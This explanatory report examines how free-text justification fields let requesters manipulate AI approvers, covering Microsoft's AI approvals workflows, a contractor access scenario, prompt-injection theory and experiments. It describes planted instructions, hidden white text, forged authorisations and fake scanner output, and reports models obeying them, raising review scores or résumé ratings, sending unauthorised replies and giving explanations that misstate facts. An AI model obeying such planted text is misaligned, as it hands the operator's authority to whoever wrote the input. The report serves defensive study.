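# Free-text justifications as a way to manipulate AI approvers

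## What an AI approver reads and who wrote it

An AI approver is a language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, used to approve, reject or escalate requests for things like refunds, purchases, days off or access to computer systems. Organisations have long automated the simplest of these decisions with fixed rules, for example by paying every claim below a set amount. Fixed rules need tidy inputs such as numbers and dates. A language model can also process ordinary prose, so an organisation can use it for cases where a person used to have to read the explanation and judge whether it was good enough.

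The requester, meaning the person or software agent that asks for approval, writes part of what the model reads. Many request forms have a justification field, a free-text box for saying why the organisation should grant the request. Ticket text, descriptions and comments can serve the same purpose. Honest requesters use the box to supply facts that the organisation's systems don't hold, but a dishonest requester can use it to lie or to give the model orders. Lying on forms is an old problem, but a language model will sometimes follow an order to approve the request, which a human clerk would not normally do.

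### From submission to decision

Microsoft (2025) introduced a product of this kind, called AI approvals, as a preview feature of Copilot Studio, its tool for building AI agents and automated workflows. The person who builds the workflow writes the decision rules in plain language and picks the documents and form entries that the model will receive. The model then returns an approval or a rejection with a short explanation. Microsoft's *FAQ for AI Approvals* gives the example of a model that reads a written justification, checks it for policy keywords and then decides, which it says basic rule-based automation cannot do. A requester who has read the policy can include those keywords in the justification.

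In Microsoft's training exercise *Expense Claims Agent with Approvals (Human-in-the-Loop)*, learners build such a workflow, and the settings are detailed enough to trace one claim from start to finish. The employee enters a date, an amount, one of four categories and a reason, then uploads a receipt. The software adds the employee's name and email address from the account they signed in with.

Next the workflow assembles the prompt, the complete input the model receives. The builder has written most of it in advance, leaving gaps for the details of each claim. The prewritten text lists the inputs and then gives four grounds for rejection: the date falls outside the period the expense policy covers, the category isn't allowed, the receipt is missing or unclear, or the claim exceeds a spending limit. When a claim arrives, the software fills the gaps with the employee's entries and the policy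 document, which it fetches from the company's files.

None of the four grounds mentions the reason for the purchase, but the prompt includes it anyway. This gives the employee a free-text channel to the model that the stated rules don't need. The software uses the name and email address only in messages to the manager and the employee, so the model never sees them. Apart from the policy, everything the model reads about the claim came from the employee. The prompt leaves out earlier claims, even though it tells the model to enforce a monthly limit, and Microsoft states that AI approvals can work only with data that the workflow supplies.

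The model returns a decision and a rationale. Microsoft's manual for the feature, *Multistage and AI approvals in agent flows (preview)*, also describes an outcome besides approval and rejection, "Analysis failed", which typically appears when the rules conflict or there is too little information. Microsoft gives the example of a $400 expense under instructions to approve anything below $500 and reject anything above $300.

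Ordinary software then enforces the answer. By default, an approval or a failed analysis moves the request to the next stage, and a rejection ends it. Approvers can read the rationale afterwards, but the routing depends only on the decision, so a poor rationale doesn't stop an approval from taking effect.

The last step in the expense exercise is escalation to a person, which depends only on the amount the employee typed. A claim above 300 euros goes to a manager, and any other claim ends as approved. A company's policy might require the typed amount to match the receipt, but none of the four grounds includes that comparison, so an employee who understates the amount may also avoid a manager's review. The message to the manager contains the employee's name, the typed amount and the same written reason, but not the receipt. On a plain reading of Microsoft's defaults, a claim of 300 euros or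 less would end as approved even if the analysis failed and the model had never approved it. This is a 45-minute lesson, and a real finance department would presumably add checks, but it shows that a plausible-looking workflow may rely very little on facts from anyone but the requester.

In some workflows, a model extracts information from a request and a fixed rule decides whether to approve it. In *Stop Copilot Auto-Approvals with a Human-in-the-Loop Flow* (Bertram, 2026), a model extracts the request type, amount, justification and urgency from a rambling email, and a rule then approves refunds of $500 or less. The rule applies the same limit every time, but the model takes the amount from the requester's own message, so anyone who can influence the extraction can influence the approval.

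Microsoft advises builders to set the model's temperature, which controls how much its answers vary, close to zero so that identical requests get identical decisions. It also says that AI approvals don't learn from past cases. Both properties are reasonable for an office process, but they mean that wording that led to an improper approval once will probably work again until somebody notices and rewrites the instructions.

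### What Microsoft advises, and where the feature stands

According to the FAQ, Microsoft did not design the system for decisions such as insurance claims, medical authorisations, loans and immigration cases, or more generally for decisions affecting health, safety, finances or legal status. The intended uses are routine, such as expenses, purchase orders, invoices, travel and time off. The boundary is unclear, since invoices are financial too. In the manual, Microsoft recommends a human stage for financial transactions, legal decisions, personnel actions and anything critical to compliance.

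Microsoft warns that images and documents may contain "special and possibly hidden instructions" that override the builder's prompt, and says a content-safety service gives some protection against these. The FAQ has no warning about requesters who lie. Its remark that decisions are only as good as the input data is about illegible scans and incomplete documents.

Microsoft planned to make AI approvals generally available on 28 October 2025 but postponed the release without naming a new date, according to a Microsoft notice that the IT firm itelio reposted. In March 2026 Microsoft still labelled the feature a preview, and it says preview features "aren't meant for production use". At the start of 2026 the feature supported GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini and o3, all several generations behind OpenAI's current models, though customers could also connect their own. AI approvals are therefore better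 evidence of how companies design such systems than of how widely companies rely on them.

Other ways to set up the same arrangement have progressed faster. Microsoft scheduled a new workflow designer for general release on 3 August 2026. In the notice, which itelio also reposted, Microsoft promises workflows that reason over emails, documents and requests and choose the next action. By late October, the company's public list of features showed as "launched" a component that places an AI agent's judgement inside a workflow (Microsoft 365 Roadmap, *Invoke agents as workflow steps with the agent node*, 2026). A builder can make an approver from such parts without using the feature of that name.

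### A contractor asks for access

In this hypothetical example of who controls what in a request, a contractor helping a company move its billing records to a new system asks for 30 days' read access to the customer database. Company policy allows this if an open work ticket requires the access and the contractor explains why. An AI approver receives six fields.

| Field | The contractor's request | Who controls it |
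|---|---|---|
| Identity | The account the contractor signed in with | The organisation |
| Role | External contractor, billing migration | The organisation |
| Resource | Customer database, read-only | The contractor chooses from the organisation's list |
| Duration | 30 days | The contractor chooses, up to any limit the organisation sets |
| Ticket number | The number of a ticket for the migration work | The contractor types it; the organisation can look it up |
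| Justification | Why the migration work needs customer records | The contractor |

Identity and role are verified attributes, facts about the request that the organisation's own systems supply. They can still be wrong if the staff directory is out of date or a thief has the contractor's password, but the contractor can't change them by writing something persuasive. Microsoft applies the same idea in its approval messages, which always show who created the workflow. According to Microsoft's *Human in the loop*, this is meant to stop people from faking the sender's identity.

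The contractor enters the resource and the duration but has little opportunity to deceive with them, because they are simply what the contractor is requesting. If the limit is 30 days, software can refuse a request for 31 without consulting a model.

The ticket number is harder to classify. The organisation can check whether the ticket exists, whether it is open and who assigned the work, and these are verified attributes once the system has fetched them. But the contractor may have written the description inside the ticket, since in many companies contractors can open or edit tickets. A workflow that looks up the ticket and pastes its description into the prompt may therefore give the contractor a second justification field that looks like a company record.

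The remaining field is the justification, the only one that can explain why this person needs these records for this job. The policy includes that question, but no database holds the answer. The organisation has less control over the justification than over any other field.

Microsoft doesn't list access to customer data among the uses for AI approvals, and such access would probably fall under the compliance-critical cases for which it recommends a human stage. Bertram tells readers that the steps of his workflow also work for access requests, but warns them not to let a model's confidence score bypass human review where access or money is at stake. Companies are perhaps more likely to have a person review requests after the model than to let the model decide alone. The model's verdict still matters in that design, because it determines which requests the person sees or what the person reads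 first.

### Prompt injection

Prompt injection is text that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions instead of its operator's. Jonathan Cefalu of the security company Preamble reported it to OpenAI in May 2022 as "command injection". A Twitter user suggested the current name that month, and the programmer Simon Willison made it widely known in September. The name echoes SQL injection, an older attack in which a database executes part of what someone typed into a web form as if it were a command. Early demonstrations were mostly pranks. In a typical one, a user told a translation program to print something else instead of translating, and the model printed it.

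These were direct injections, meaning the attacker typed to the model. In February 2023 Kai Greshake and colleagues described indirect prompt injection, in which the attacker's text arrives inside material the model is given to process, such as a web page, an email or a document. The attacker never needs to open the application, because someone else can ask the model to summarise a page that contains the attacker's instructions. That August the UK's National Cyber Security Centre suggested that the weakness might be inherent in the technology. Language models take in their instructions and their material as one stream of text, and nothing reliably separates the two.

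Injection through a justification field is indirect on this definition, because the approver receives the contractor's words as material to assess. The expense exercise contains both routes. An instruction the employee types into the opening chat with the agent would be a direct injection, while the same instruction in the reason field reaches the approver inside the claim. Usage varies, and some writers call any attack through a user's own input direct. The incentive matters more than the label. In Greshake's setting, the model reads a stranger's text for a user who wants an accurate answer, whereas an approver routinely reads text written by the person who gains from approval.

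### Planted instructions and false claims

Suppose the contractor has no need for the customer database but wants to copy it. One method is a planted instruction, a command to the model placed in the requester's text. The contractor uses the justification field to tell the model to approve the request whatever the policy requires. The command may be in plain view or hidden where a human reviewer would miss it, for instance as white text on a white page in an attachment. The attack works only if the model treats the command as though the company had written it.

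The other method is a false claim that contains no command but would justify approval if believed. The contractor writes that the project manager has agreed to the access, or that the migration cannot finish without a check of live customer records. The model may then approve the request while following the company's instructions exactly, because the stated facts satisfy the policy.

The difference matters because a model that obeyed only its operator would ignore planted instructions but be just as vulnerable to false claims. Even an ordinary, gullible model is protected from both a lie about the project manager's approval and a command to approve if the software looks up the manager's decision in the company's records and itself refuses any request without that approval. If the software only adds the record to the prompt, the lie still fails, but the model can obey a planted instruction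 to ignore the record.

Commands to the approver are also easier to detect than false claims. Honest contractors have little reason to write a command in a justification, so a filter or an attentive reader can look for one. A false claim may match, word for word, what an honest colleague wrote last week about a real migration, so someone has to check it against evidence outside the text.

Some justifications fall close to the line between a false claim and a planted instruction. A contractor might format part of the justification to look like output from the company's security scanner, with a line showing that the request has passed. This counts as a false claim because it contains no command. But like a planted instruction, it exploits confusion about who wrote the text, and a workflow that clearly marked the requester's text might stop it. Requesters can also combine the methods, or write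 nothing false and rely on urgency and a confident tone.

### Other settings with the same structure

Few experiments on this subject use access requests. Many use similar settings where the interested party also writes what the model reads. What these experiments imply for the contractor depends partly on how much the approver can check.

In code review, a programmer submits a change to a program with a description of what it does, and a model may help decide whether to accept it. The description works as a justification field, but the reviewer also has the code and can in principle compare the two or run tests. In manuscript review, the model has less to check the text against, because the author wrote the whole paper and the model usually can't repeat the experiment. In advertisement review, the advertiser writes the advertisement and generally controls the web page it links to, but the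 platform may have its own records of the advertiser's identity and earlier campaigns.

Software agents that ask for permission are the newest case. An agent may pause to ask before it sends an email, deletes a file or makes a payment. Microsoft 365 Roadmap's *Enabling makers to require human approval for tool calls* (2026) covers a control that Microsoft was developing for Copilot Studio in September 2026, in which the agent's request describes what it intends to do and a person approves or denies it. OpenAI's Codex Auto-review and Anthropic's Claude Code auto mode give that decision to a model. Unlike the contractor's approver, this approver can often see the proposed action itself. But the requester is now a language model too. It may have picked up a planted instruction from a web page earlier, and it can then write a sincere-sounding justification for an action that its user never wanted.

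## Theoretical arguments about why justifications can mislead a model

The oldest theoretical worry about AI approvers is that the model will mistake the contractor's words for the company's, because both arrive in the same prompt.

### The confused deputy

*The Confused Deputy*, a 1988 article by Norm Hardy, gave security engineers a name for a related problem. It describes a compiler (a program that translates code) at Tymshare, a company that rented out computer time. The compiler had permission to write in its own directory so that it could update a statistics file, but the same directory held the company's billing records. Users could name a file to receive debugging output. One user, who had no permission to write to the billing file, gave its name, and the compiler overwrote it using the permission it had been given for the statistics file.

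Hardy argued that the compiler held authority from two parties and couldn't keep the two separate. He proposed using capabilities, tokens that each identify a file and carry the right to write to it. A user can then point the compiler to a file only by handing over a right that the user already holds.

An AI approver is a deputy in the same position. The company gives it the power to grant access, and the contractor supplies part of the text it acts on. If the contractor plants an instruction in that text and the approver follows it, the approver uses the company's power to carry out the contractor's order. Hardy's remedy doesn't directly apply, because the contractor is requesting access they don't have, and the company can't require them to hold it already. The company has to compare the request with something else, such as a record of the work a manager assigned.

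*The Agent Clicks Approve* (Hossen, 2026) tested a comparison of this kind on browser agents, which are models that operate a web browser while the user is signed in. The agents had routine tasks, such as summarising a page, and Hossen planted a two-sentence note on the page. In all 73 runs without a defence, the agent approved an outsider's access to the account or registered an outside address to receive the account's billing events. Hossen then had the service check each request against a list of what the user's task authorised, fixed before the agent started. The agents still sent the improper request in all 70 runs with this check, but the service refused every one. However, Hossen supplied the list directly, and software that had to derive it from a user's loosely worded task would make mistakes.

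### Where the SQL comparison fails

The standard defence against SQL injection, the database attack that prompt injection is named after, seems to offer a neater fix. Programmers use parameterised queries, which send the database a command with gaps in it and send a website visitor's entries separately. The database interprets the command before filling the gaps, so nothing in an entry can change the command.

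The gaps in Microsoft's expense prompt look similar, but software fills them before the model receives anything.

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre considers it dangerous to compare prompt injection to SQL injection. In December 2025 its technical director for platforms research, David C, explained in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* that a language model has no separate operations for instructions and data. It only predicts the next token, a short piece of text, from all the tokens so far. Marking the requester's words as data, or training a model to give them less weight, can make attacks harder but doesn't create a boundary between data and instructions. In one example, a model has a role close to an approver's. It scores CVs for a recruiter, and a candidate hides an instruction in a CV telling the model to pass it.

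David C therefore calls language models "inherently confusable" deputies. Programmers can fix an ordinary confused deputy like Hardy's compiler, but the operator of a language model can only make attacks less likely and less damaging, and should perhaps not use a model at all where the remaining risk is intolerable. This is an expert's judgement about current technology, and David C says only that there is "a good chance" that nobody will ever fix prompt injection the way programmers fixed SQL injection.

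The article also repeats a rule of thumb from an online discussion, that a model's privileges should drop to those of whoever wrote the text it is processing. Taken literally, the rule would make AI approvers impossible, because a model with only the contractor's privileges couldn't grant the contractor anything.

### Evidence and proofs about the missing boundary

Developers wrap each part of a prompt in role tags that label it as coming from the operator, the user, an outside document or the model's own reasoning. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) examined whether models represent these labels internally. The researchers put identical passages inside different tags and trained a simple classifier to recognise, from the model's internal activity, which tag surrounded a passage. When they applied it to a conversation about gardening, the style of the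 text overrode its label. Text written like the model's own reasoning registered as reasoning with 85% probability under the correct tags, 83% with no tags and 85% when the researchers labelled all of it as the user's. The paper reports similar confusion in other models, which suggests that a justification written like an operator's instruction could acquire some of an operator's authority.

That is evidence about particular models. Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, tried to prove something about a whole class of them, those that turn trusted and untrusted text into the same kind of internal representation. Suppose an ideal observer sees one such representation and must say whether trusted or untrusted text produced it, with both equally likely beforehand. The observer's lowest possible error rate is

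½ × (1 − TV)

where TV, the total variation distance, measures how far the two sets of representations differ. It is 1 if they never overlap and 0 if they are identical. With a TV of 0.98, the observer would still be wrong 1% of the time.

So perfect recognition requires that the two sets never overlap. For single words the overlap is obvious, since "the" has the same initial representation whoever wrote it. Deeper in the model, where each representation also reflects the surrounding text, Pant and colleagues assume the overlap without proving it. They conclude that no mechanism inside such a model can guarantee that its decisions never depend on irrelevant features of the text's encoding, and this conclusion relies heavily on that assumption. The theorem gives no estimate of how often an attack would succeed, and it does not apply to systems where software outside the model makes the authorisation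 decision.

*The Defense Trilemma* (2026) contains a similar theorem about wrappers, programs that alter a prompt before the model receives it. A wrapper that treats similar prompts similarly and leaves safe prompts unchanged must let some borderline prompts through. A defence that refuses certain requests treats some similar prompts differently, so it's unclear how much the result means for an approver, which only says yes or no. Both papers make it unreasonable to expect a perfect filter inside or around the model, but they give a company little help in judging how good an imperfect one can be.

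### One message in two situations

In *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* (May 2026, revised November), Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian argue that separating instructions from data is the wrong goal for a defense, because an attack can work by misdescribing the situation. They borrow the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity, which holds that whether it is appropriate to share information depends on the sender, the recipient, the person it is about, the type of information and the conditions under which it may be shared. They extend the theory from sharing information to taking actions. An attacker can make a false claim about any of these factors that, if true, would make the action appropriate.

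A forged approval from the project manager would be one case. If the approver accepts such statements, it will sometimes help a thief, and if it rejects them, it will block contractors whose managers did approve. Even an approver that has the basic facts right can misjudge what the company would want. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian give the example of an email that asks an assistant to confirm a meeting because an important client has been waiting and may leave. Confirming helps the user if this is true, but the same sentence is an attack if the sender made it up.

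The revised version turns this into a short theorem. It considers two situations in which the approver receives exactly the same information, including everything the organisation has verified. In one, approval is right. In the other, an attacker has only made it look right. The approver can't tell the two apart, so it approves with the same probability, *p*, in both. It therefore wrongly approves the attack with probability *p* and wrongly blocks the honest request with probability 1 − *p*. These add up to 1, so at least one of them is 50% or more.

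The proof is hard to fault, but its conclusion depends on whether such pairs exist. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian state that the theorem doesn't show that the pairs exist in every deployment, and that further verification can remove them. The theorem is therefore a conditional result, which is weaker than an impossibility result. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian argue informally for the broader claim that attackers can always invent a context that the available checks don't cover, and the "always" in the title depends on that informal argument.

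Whether the model can tell if the contractor is being honest depends on the claim. If software looks up the manager's decision, the model can distinguish an honest report of that decision from a dishonest one. But there may be no database to check a statement that the migration needs a test against live records, in which case honest and dishonest versions of the statement still look alike. Sending the request to a person helps only if the person can find out something the model couldn't, for example by phoning the project manager.

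The theorem also doesn't include how common each situation is. If 999 honest contractors send a given message for every thief who sends it, an approver that always approves it makes one mistake in 1,000. That error rate would be excellent for taxi receipts but possibly disastrous for a customer database.

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian also built pairs of business emails, one hostile and one benign, about matters such as expense reports and audits. The hostile email claims that the recipient's AI assistant already has clearance to reply, while the benign one merely invites a reply. The emails are otherwise almost identical, and both mention an assistant so that the word can't be used to tell them apart. But the user's instructions also differ. In the hostile case the user has asked only for something like a summary, while in the benign case the user has asked the assistant to deal with such messages.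 An assistant that took its permissions only from the user could therefore get every pair right. The pairs test whether models keep track of who is entitled to authorise them, and aren't examples of the indistinguishable situations in the theorem.

Models often failed this easier test. When the user's instructions didn't permit replies, the baseline model replied to 54.0% of the emails that claimed authority and 49.8% of neutral ones, so most of the failures had little to do with the false claim. Deliberate attacks, in which a second model rewrote the emails after each failure, worked far better. Claude Sonnet 4.6 sent an unauthorised reply in 145 of 150 scenarios, compared with a rate of 0.67% for unrevised emails. The most common successful method was to forge an earlier message from the user. Checking the user's sent mail would presumably have exposed many of these forgeries, which fits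 the exception in the theorem.

Hossen cites the argument without disputing it. Work on false claims in software catalogues is perhaps the closest thing to a reply, since it offers a way to reject some claims without finding out whether they are true.

### Claims without commands

A model that never obeyed the contractor could still be misled by false claims, because the company asks for a justification so that the model will take it into account. Pant and colleagues' security property explicitly allows the meaning of untrusted text to influence decisions, so a model could satisfy it and still believe every false claim it reads.

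Louck, Dvir and Stulman (2026), in *Standing, Not Truth*, isolated this problem by having coding agents choose between two software packages. One package's description contained no instructions but made a false statement about its rival, for instance that development of the rival had stopped. In the main test, the agent picked that package in all 72 trials, though other models ranged from never picking it to almost always picking it. When Louck and colleagues labelled each description as its publisher's own assertion, the agent repeated the label but still reasoned from the claim, and again chose wrongly in all 72 trials. Hardy's diagnosis doesn't fit this case, since the user had authorised the agent to install either package and the agent used that authority on the user's behalf, but relied on a false claim.

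They propose checking a speaker's standing, meaning whether the speaker is entitled to make a claim about a given subject. For example, a publisher may describe its own package but may not declare someone else's abandoned. The catalogue already records who owns each package, so software can apply the rule without knowing the state of either one.

Under this rule, an approver would disregard the contractor's statement that the project manager has agreed, because only the manager has standing to say so. It would consider the statement that the contractor's own work requires live customer records. Louck and colleagues acknowledge that standing gives no protection against false claims people make about themselves, and a justification consists largely of claims the requester makes about themselves.

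### Cheap talk

Economists call a statement cheap talk if making it has no direct effect on anyone's payoff, so that it matters only through the listener's response. Farrell and Rabin (1996), in *Cheap Talk*, describe an employer who must place Sally in a demanding or an undemanding job without knowing her ability. If Sally would be miserable in the wrong job, she has no reason to lie, and the employer can believe her. If the demanding job pays better and she wants it whatever her ability, she will always claim high ability, so the employer learns nothing from her claim.

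*Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) shows that when the speaker's and listener's interests partly agree, the speaker can credibly say only which of several broad ranges the truth lies in. *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982)* (Kono and Kandori, 2021) corrects errors in the proof and confirms the theorem. *Lecture 4* of an MIT course (Wolitzky, 2024) sets out a simple version that can be applied to the length of the contractor's access.

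Suppose the work needs between 0 and 100 days, with every length equally likely. The company wants to grant exactly what the work needs, the contractor always wants 10 days more, and each side's dissatisfaction grows with the square of the distance from its ideal. The contractor can credibly report only whether the need is below or above 30 days, and the company grants the middle of the reported range, which is 15 or 65 days. A contractor who needs 20 days would like 30, but has no reason to exaggerate, because the only available lie would get 65 days, which is further from 30 than 15 is. If the contractor wanted 25 or more extra days, no report would be credible.

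The problem is worse when the decision is whether to grant access at all, because honest contractors and thieves both want a yes. Wolitzky notes that if the speaker always wants the same one of two answers, no equilibrium (a situation in which neither side could do better by behaving differently) is informative. If some wording raised the chance of approval, thieves would use it too, and it would stop distinguishing them from honest contractors.

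Real justifications aren't quite this worthless. Farrell and Rabin observe that people lie less than the theory predicts. A contractor whose lie stays on file may also lose the contract over it. Even when a justification can't help a company decide whether to grant access, it can help the company decide which access to grant. For example, a contractor who wants access to one of two databases may have no reason to lie about which one the migration uses. Some statements also point to evidence. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* contrasts cheap talk with verifiable disclosure, in which a speaker can withhold information but can't lie about it. A ticket number is closer to verifiable disclosure if someone looks it up.

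Cheap talk theory also assumes that the listener understands the speaker's incentives and discounts the message accordingly. Under the theory, an unverified justification deserves little weight, but an AI approver may not discount it and may give it much more.

### The contractor's request in numbers

A calculation with invented numbers shows how much checking a justification helps. Suppose that 1 in 1,000 requests for the customer database is malicious. A plausible justification accompanies 95% of honest requests and 90% of malicious ones, since a thief can write one nearly as well as an honest requester. A check of the company's records finds a matching work ticket for 90% of honest requests but only 2% of malicious ones. Out of a million requests, 1,000 are malicious, and a plausible justification and a matching ticket separate them from the honest ones as follows.

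| What the company knows | Honest requests | Malicious requests | Risk that a request is malicious |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 999,000 | 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| The text is plausible | 949,050 | 900 | 1 in 1,056 |
| The text is implausible | 49,950 | 100 | About 1 in 500 |
| The ticket matches | 899,100 | 20 | About 1 in 45,000 |
| No ticket matches | 99,900 | 980 | About 1 in 103 |

The risk in each row is the number of malicious requests divided by all the requests in that row. A plausible text barely changes the risk, because such text is almost as common among thieves as among honest contractors. The size of the change depends on the ratio of the honest contractors' rate to the thieves' rate, which is 95 to 90 for the text and 90 to 2, or 45 to 1, for the ticket.

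The ticket check fails for 99,900 honest requests, which the company needs to handle some other way. Its benefit also depends on who controls the tickets. If contractors can open their own tickets, and half of the malicious requests therefore have a match, the risk after a match rises to about 1 in 1,800, which is not much lower than the risk before the check.

### Software that improves the justification

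The gap between 95% and 90% may be an overestimate, because software now helps people write justifications. *Artificial Intelligence Agent to Improve Access-Privilege Justifications* (Massaguer, 2025), a technical disclosure, describes an agent for staff who request access to production software. The agent collects their past requests and justifications, looks up related bug reports and suggests better wording. Staff rate the suggestions, and the ratings help to improve the agent. The disclosure isn't evidence that anyone uses the agent, but the access-management company Apono, now part of 1Password, has released a feature that teaches users what a good justification looks like. Apono also plans to add minimum quality thresholds and to fill in justifications from similar past requests.

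Such tools could make honest requests easier to check, for example by prompting a contractor to cite the right bug report. They also remove clumsy writing as a warning sign. If 99% of honest requests and 99% of malicious ones came with a plausible text, the chance that a request is malicious would still be 1 in 1,000 after reading it. Text filled in from past requests could especially help a thief using a stolen account, who would no longer need to know what a normal request looks like.

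Hiring provides some field evidence of the same effect. *Signaling in the Age of AI* (Cui, Dias and Ye, 2025) studies Freelancer.com, an online labour platform that gave some workers an AI tool for writing cover letters. Access to the tool made letters match job posts more closely, but the correlation between a well-matched letter and a callback from the employer fell by 52%, and by more among experienced employers. Employers relied more on workers' records of past jobs, much as the calculation implies they should. However, cover letters aren't access requests, and the study measured employers' responses, not fraud.

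## Experiments with planted instructions

To test whether a planted instruction works, researchers can have a model judge the same submission twice, once as written and once with the instruction added. If everything else stays the same, a different verdict must come from the instruction or from ordinary variation between runs. Most of these experiments use scientific papers, because some conferences publish submissions with their human reviews.

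### Commands in scientific papers

Keuper (2025), in *Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Generated Reviews of Scientific Publications*, had ten models review 1,000 papers submitted to ICLR 2024, a machine-learning conference. The models used ICLR's rating scale, on which 6 or more leans towards acceptance, and were told that ICLR accepts fewer than a quarter of papers. Each paper came in one version without a command, one with a short text asking for high scores, and one with a short text asking for low scores. The table shows the percentage of papers that each model rated 6 or higher, and the last column shows the percentage of its ratings that weren't on the scale.

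| Model | No command | Command to praise | Command to criticise | Invalid ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 54 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5 nano | 94 | 99 | 0 | 0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 94 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 85 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 98 | 99 | 47 | 56 |
| Mistral Medium | 99 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Ministral 8B | 89 | 90 | 42 | 7 |
| DeepSeek R1 70B | 6 | 5 | 5 | 70 |
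| Llama 3.1 70B | 14 | 17 | 13 | 56 |
| Qwen3 32B | 12 | 14 | 17 | 60 |

GPT-5 mini gives the clearest result, because it favoured about half of the papers without a command and all of them with a command to praise. The other models that reacted already favoured at least 85% of papers without a command, compared with 43% for the human reviewers, so a command to praise could change little. They visibly obeyed only the command to criticise. *Beyond Imitation* (2026), which tested hidden text in rejected ICLR papers, has a similar problem. The models rated even the unaltered papers above the borderline, perhaps because the authors had improved them before posting them online.

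Three models hardly reacted to either command. All three also gave ratings that the form doesn't allow, such as 4, in more than half of their reviews. Keuper speculates that being able to follow instructions precisely makes a model easier to manipulate. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite doesn't fit this explanation well, since it gave just as many invalid ratings as Llama and still reacted strongly to the command to criticise. In any case, a company is unlikely to choose an approver that often fills in forms incorrectly.

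Two features of the set-up favoured the attack. Keuper put the command directly before the paper's text, where a model could reasonably take it for a remark by the person requesting the review. The main experiment also skipped extracting hidden text from a PDF. In a separate check, ChatGPT and software that extracts the text stored in the file kept white or tiny text, but Gemini's web service and software that reads each page as an image lost it. A hidden command can therefore fail before it reaches the model. This barrier doesn't exist for a plain-text justification field, because the workflow copies its contents straight into the prompt.

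### Newer models and different wording

*LLM-as-a-Reviewer* (Li, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) repeated the comparison with 12 models and 898 papers from three conferences, this time with the command inside the document. An altered font made the text look like a harmless notice to a person, while software extracted an order to write a positive review. The table covers the smaller OpenAI models and Google's Flash models. It shows the percentage of papers whose rating rose with the command, counting only papers that the model had rated below 8 without it.

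| Model | Released | NeurIPS 2022 papers | ICLR 2023 papers | ICLR 2025 papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | July 2024 | 96.4 | 91.9 | 25.8 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | April 2025 | 55.0 | 59.2 | 12.4 |
| GPT-5 mini | August 2025 | 20.2 | 10.2 | 14.3 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | March 2026 | 22.1 | 8.1 | 8.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | June 2025 | 77.1 | 76.0 | 74.5 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | December 2025 | 74.2 | 73.3 | 74.3 |
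| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | May 2026 | 78.6 | 73.6 | 75.6 |

OpenAI's models became much more resistant, at least on the two older sets of papers. On the ICLR 2025 papers, even GPT-4o mini raised only a quarter of its ratings, so there was less room for improvement. Google's models didn't improve in 11 months, although Flash-Lite is a cheaper line and not a direct successor to Flash. Claude Haiku 4.5, which Anthropic released in October 2025, raised between 9% and 13% of its ratings. Some of these remaining rises may be ordinary variation between runs.

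Li and colleagues also counted how many papers reached a rating of 8. None did with GPT-5.4 mini, but the model had rated at least 99% of all papers below 8 to begin with. A strict reviewer's ratings have to rise further to reach 8, so this measure depends on strictness as well as resistance.

A more serious limitation is that the main comparison used a single well-known command, which tells the model to ignore its earlier instructions. Other wordings can work much better. In *Give a Positive Review Only*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2025) hid four texts, all copied from real manuscripts, in 100 ICLR 2025 papers and had five models review each version three times. The well-known command barely changed GPT-5's average rating, from 5.73 to 5.78 out of 10, but a longer text in the style of reviewing guidelines raised it to 6.97. The command also had little effect on Gemini 2.5 Pro, but a text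 that combined two kinds of order raised that model's average from 7.03 to 8.94 and DeepSeek-Chat's from 7.06 to 9.86.

Zhou and colleagues suggest that GPT-5's training targets openly hostile phrases. If so, part of the improvement in OpenAI's models may come from recognising a famous attack. A contractor who words the instruction differently would then benefit less from reading about the old attack, but would also be little affected by its failure. GPT-5 mini's results fit this explanation. With Keuper's politely worded command, almost every paper rated below 6 rose to at least 6. With Li and colleagues' command, only 10% of the ICLR 2023 papers rated below 8 rose at all. The rating scale was the same, but the placement of the command and the rest of the prompt also differed, so wording may not explain the whole gap.

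### Job applications

Hiring is closer to access approval, because the model compares an applicant's own account with a list of requirements. In *AI Security Beyond Core Domains*, Mu, Liu and colleagues (2025) paired LinkedIn profiles with real job advertisements and had models classify each candidate as no match, a potential match or a strong match. They tested 150 pairs and counted an attack as successful if the candidate moved up a class. A direct command succeeded in 8.1% of cases with Gemini 2.5 Flash, 12.6% with GPT-4o mini and 39.0% with Claude 3.5 Haiku.

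GPT-5 mini's rate fell from 92.3% at the minimal reasoning setting to 20.6% at the high one. Companies choose this setting, often with cost in mind, so the difference could matter a lot in practice. But hidden lists of job-related keywords, which contain no command, succeeded about as often at the minimal setting (93.7%, against 9.1% at the high one). The model may therefore have been upgrading candidates after almost any addition to the profile, so the 92.3% isn't a reliable measure of obedience.

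Attackers were more successful when they changed the rules than when they told the model what result to give. When the planted text altered the job's requirements, GPT-4o mini moved 97.5% of candidates up a class. The contractor's equivalent would be a justification that appears to restate the company's access policy but loosens it.

Roy, Majumdar and Deb (2026), in *Can AI Judge You?*, tested four newer models in November. They planted three kinds of text in résumés: an order to shortlist the candidate, a claim that someone had authorised an exception, and a looser standard of evidence. Without safeguards, three of the four models frequently complied. GPT-OSS-120B stopped complying once the prompt warned that a résumé is evidence and never a source of instructions. Nemotron-3-Ultra kept complying even when the researchers also marked the résumé's text throughout. Roy and colleagues summarise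 the safeguards' effect as a fall from about 96% to below 6%, but this evidently doesn't describe every model.

They also checked the explanations that came with the decisions, pooling the results for planted text and for improper requests by staff. In all 93 cases where the manipulation reversed a decision, the explanation acquired a new fault. Some explanations contradicted the decision, which an attentive manager might notice. Others listed a missing qualification as present, which a manager would have to open the résumé to discover. In 2,098 cases where the decision did not change, only eight explanations acquired such a fault.

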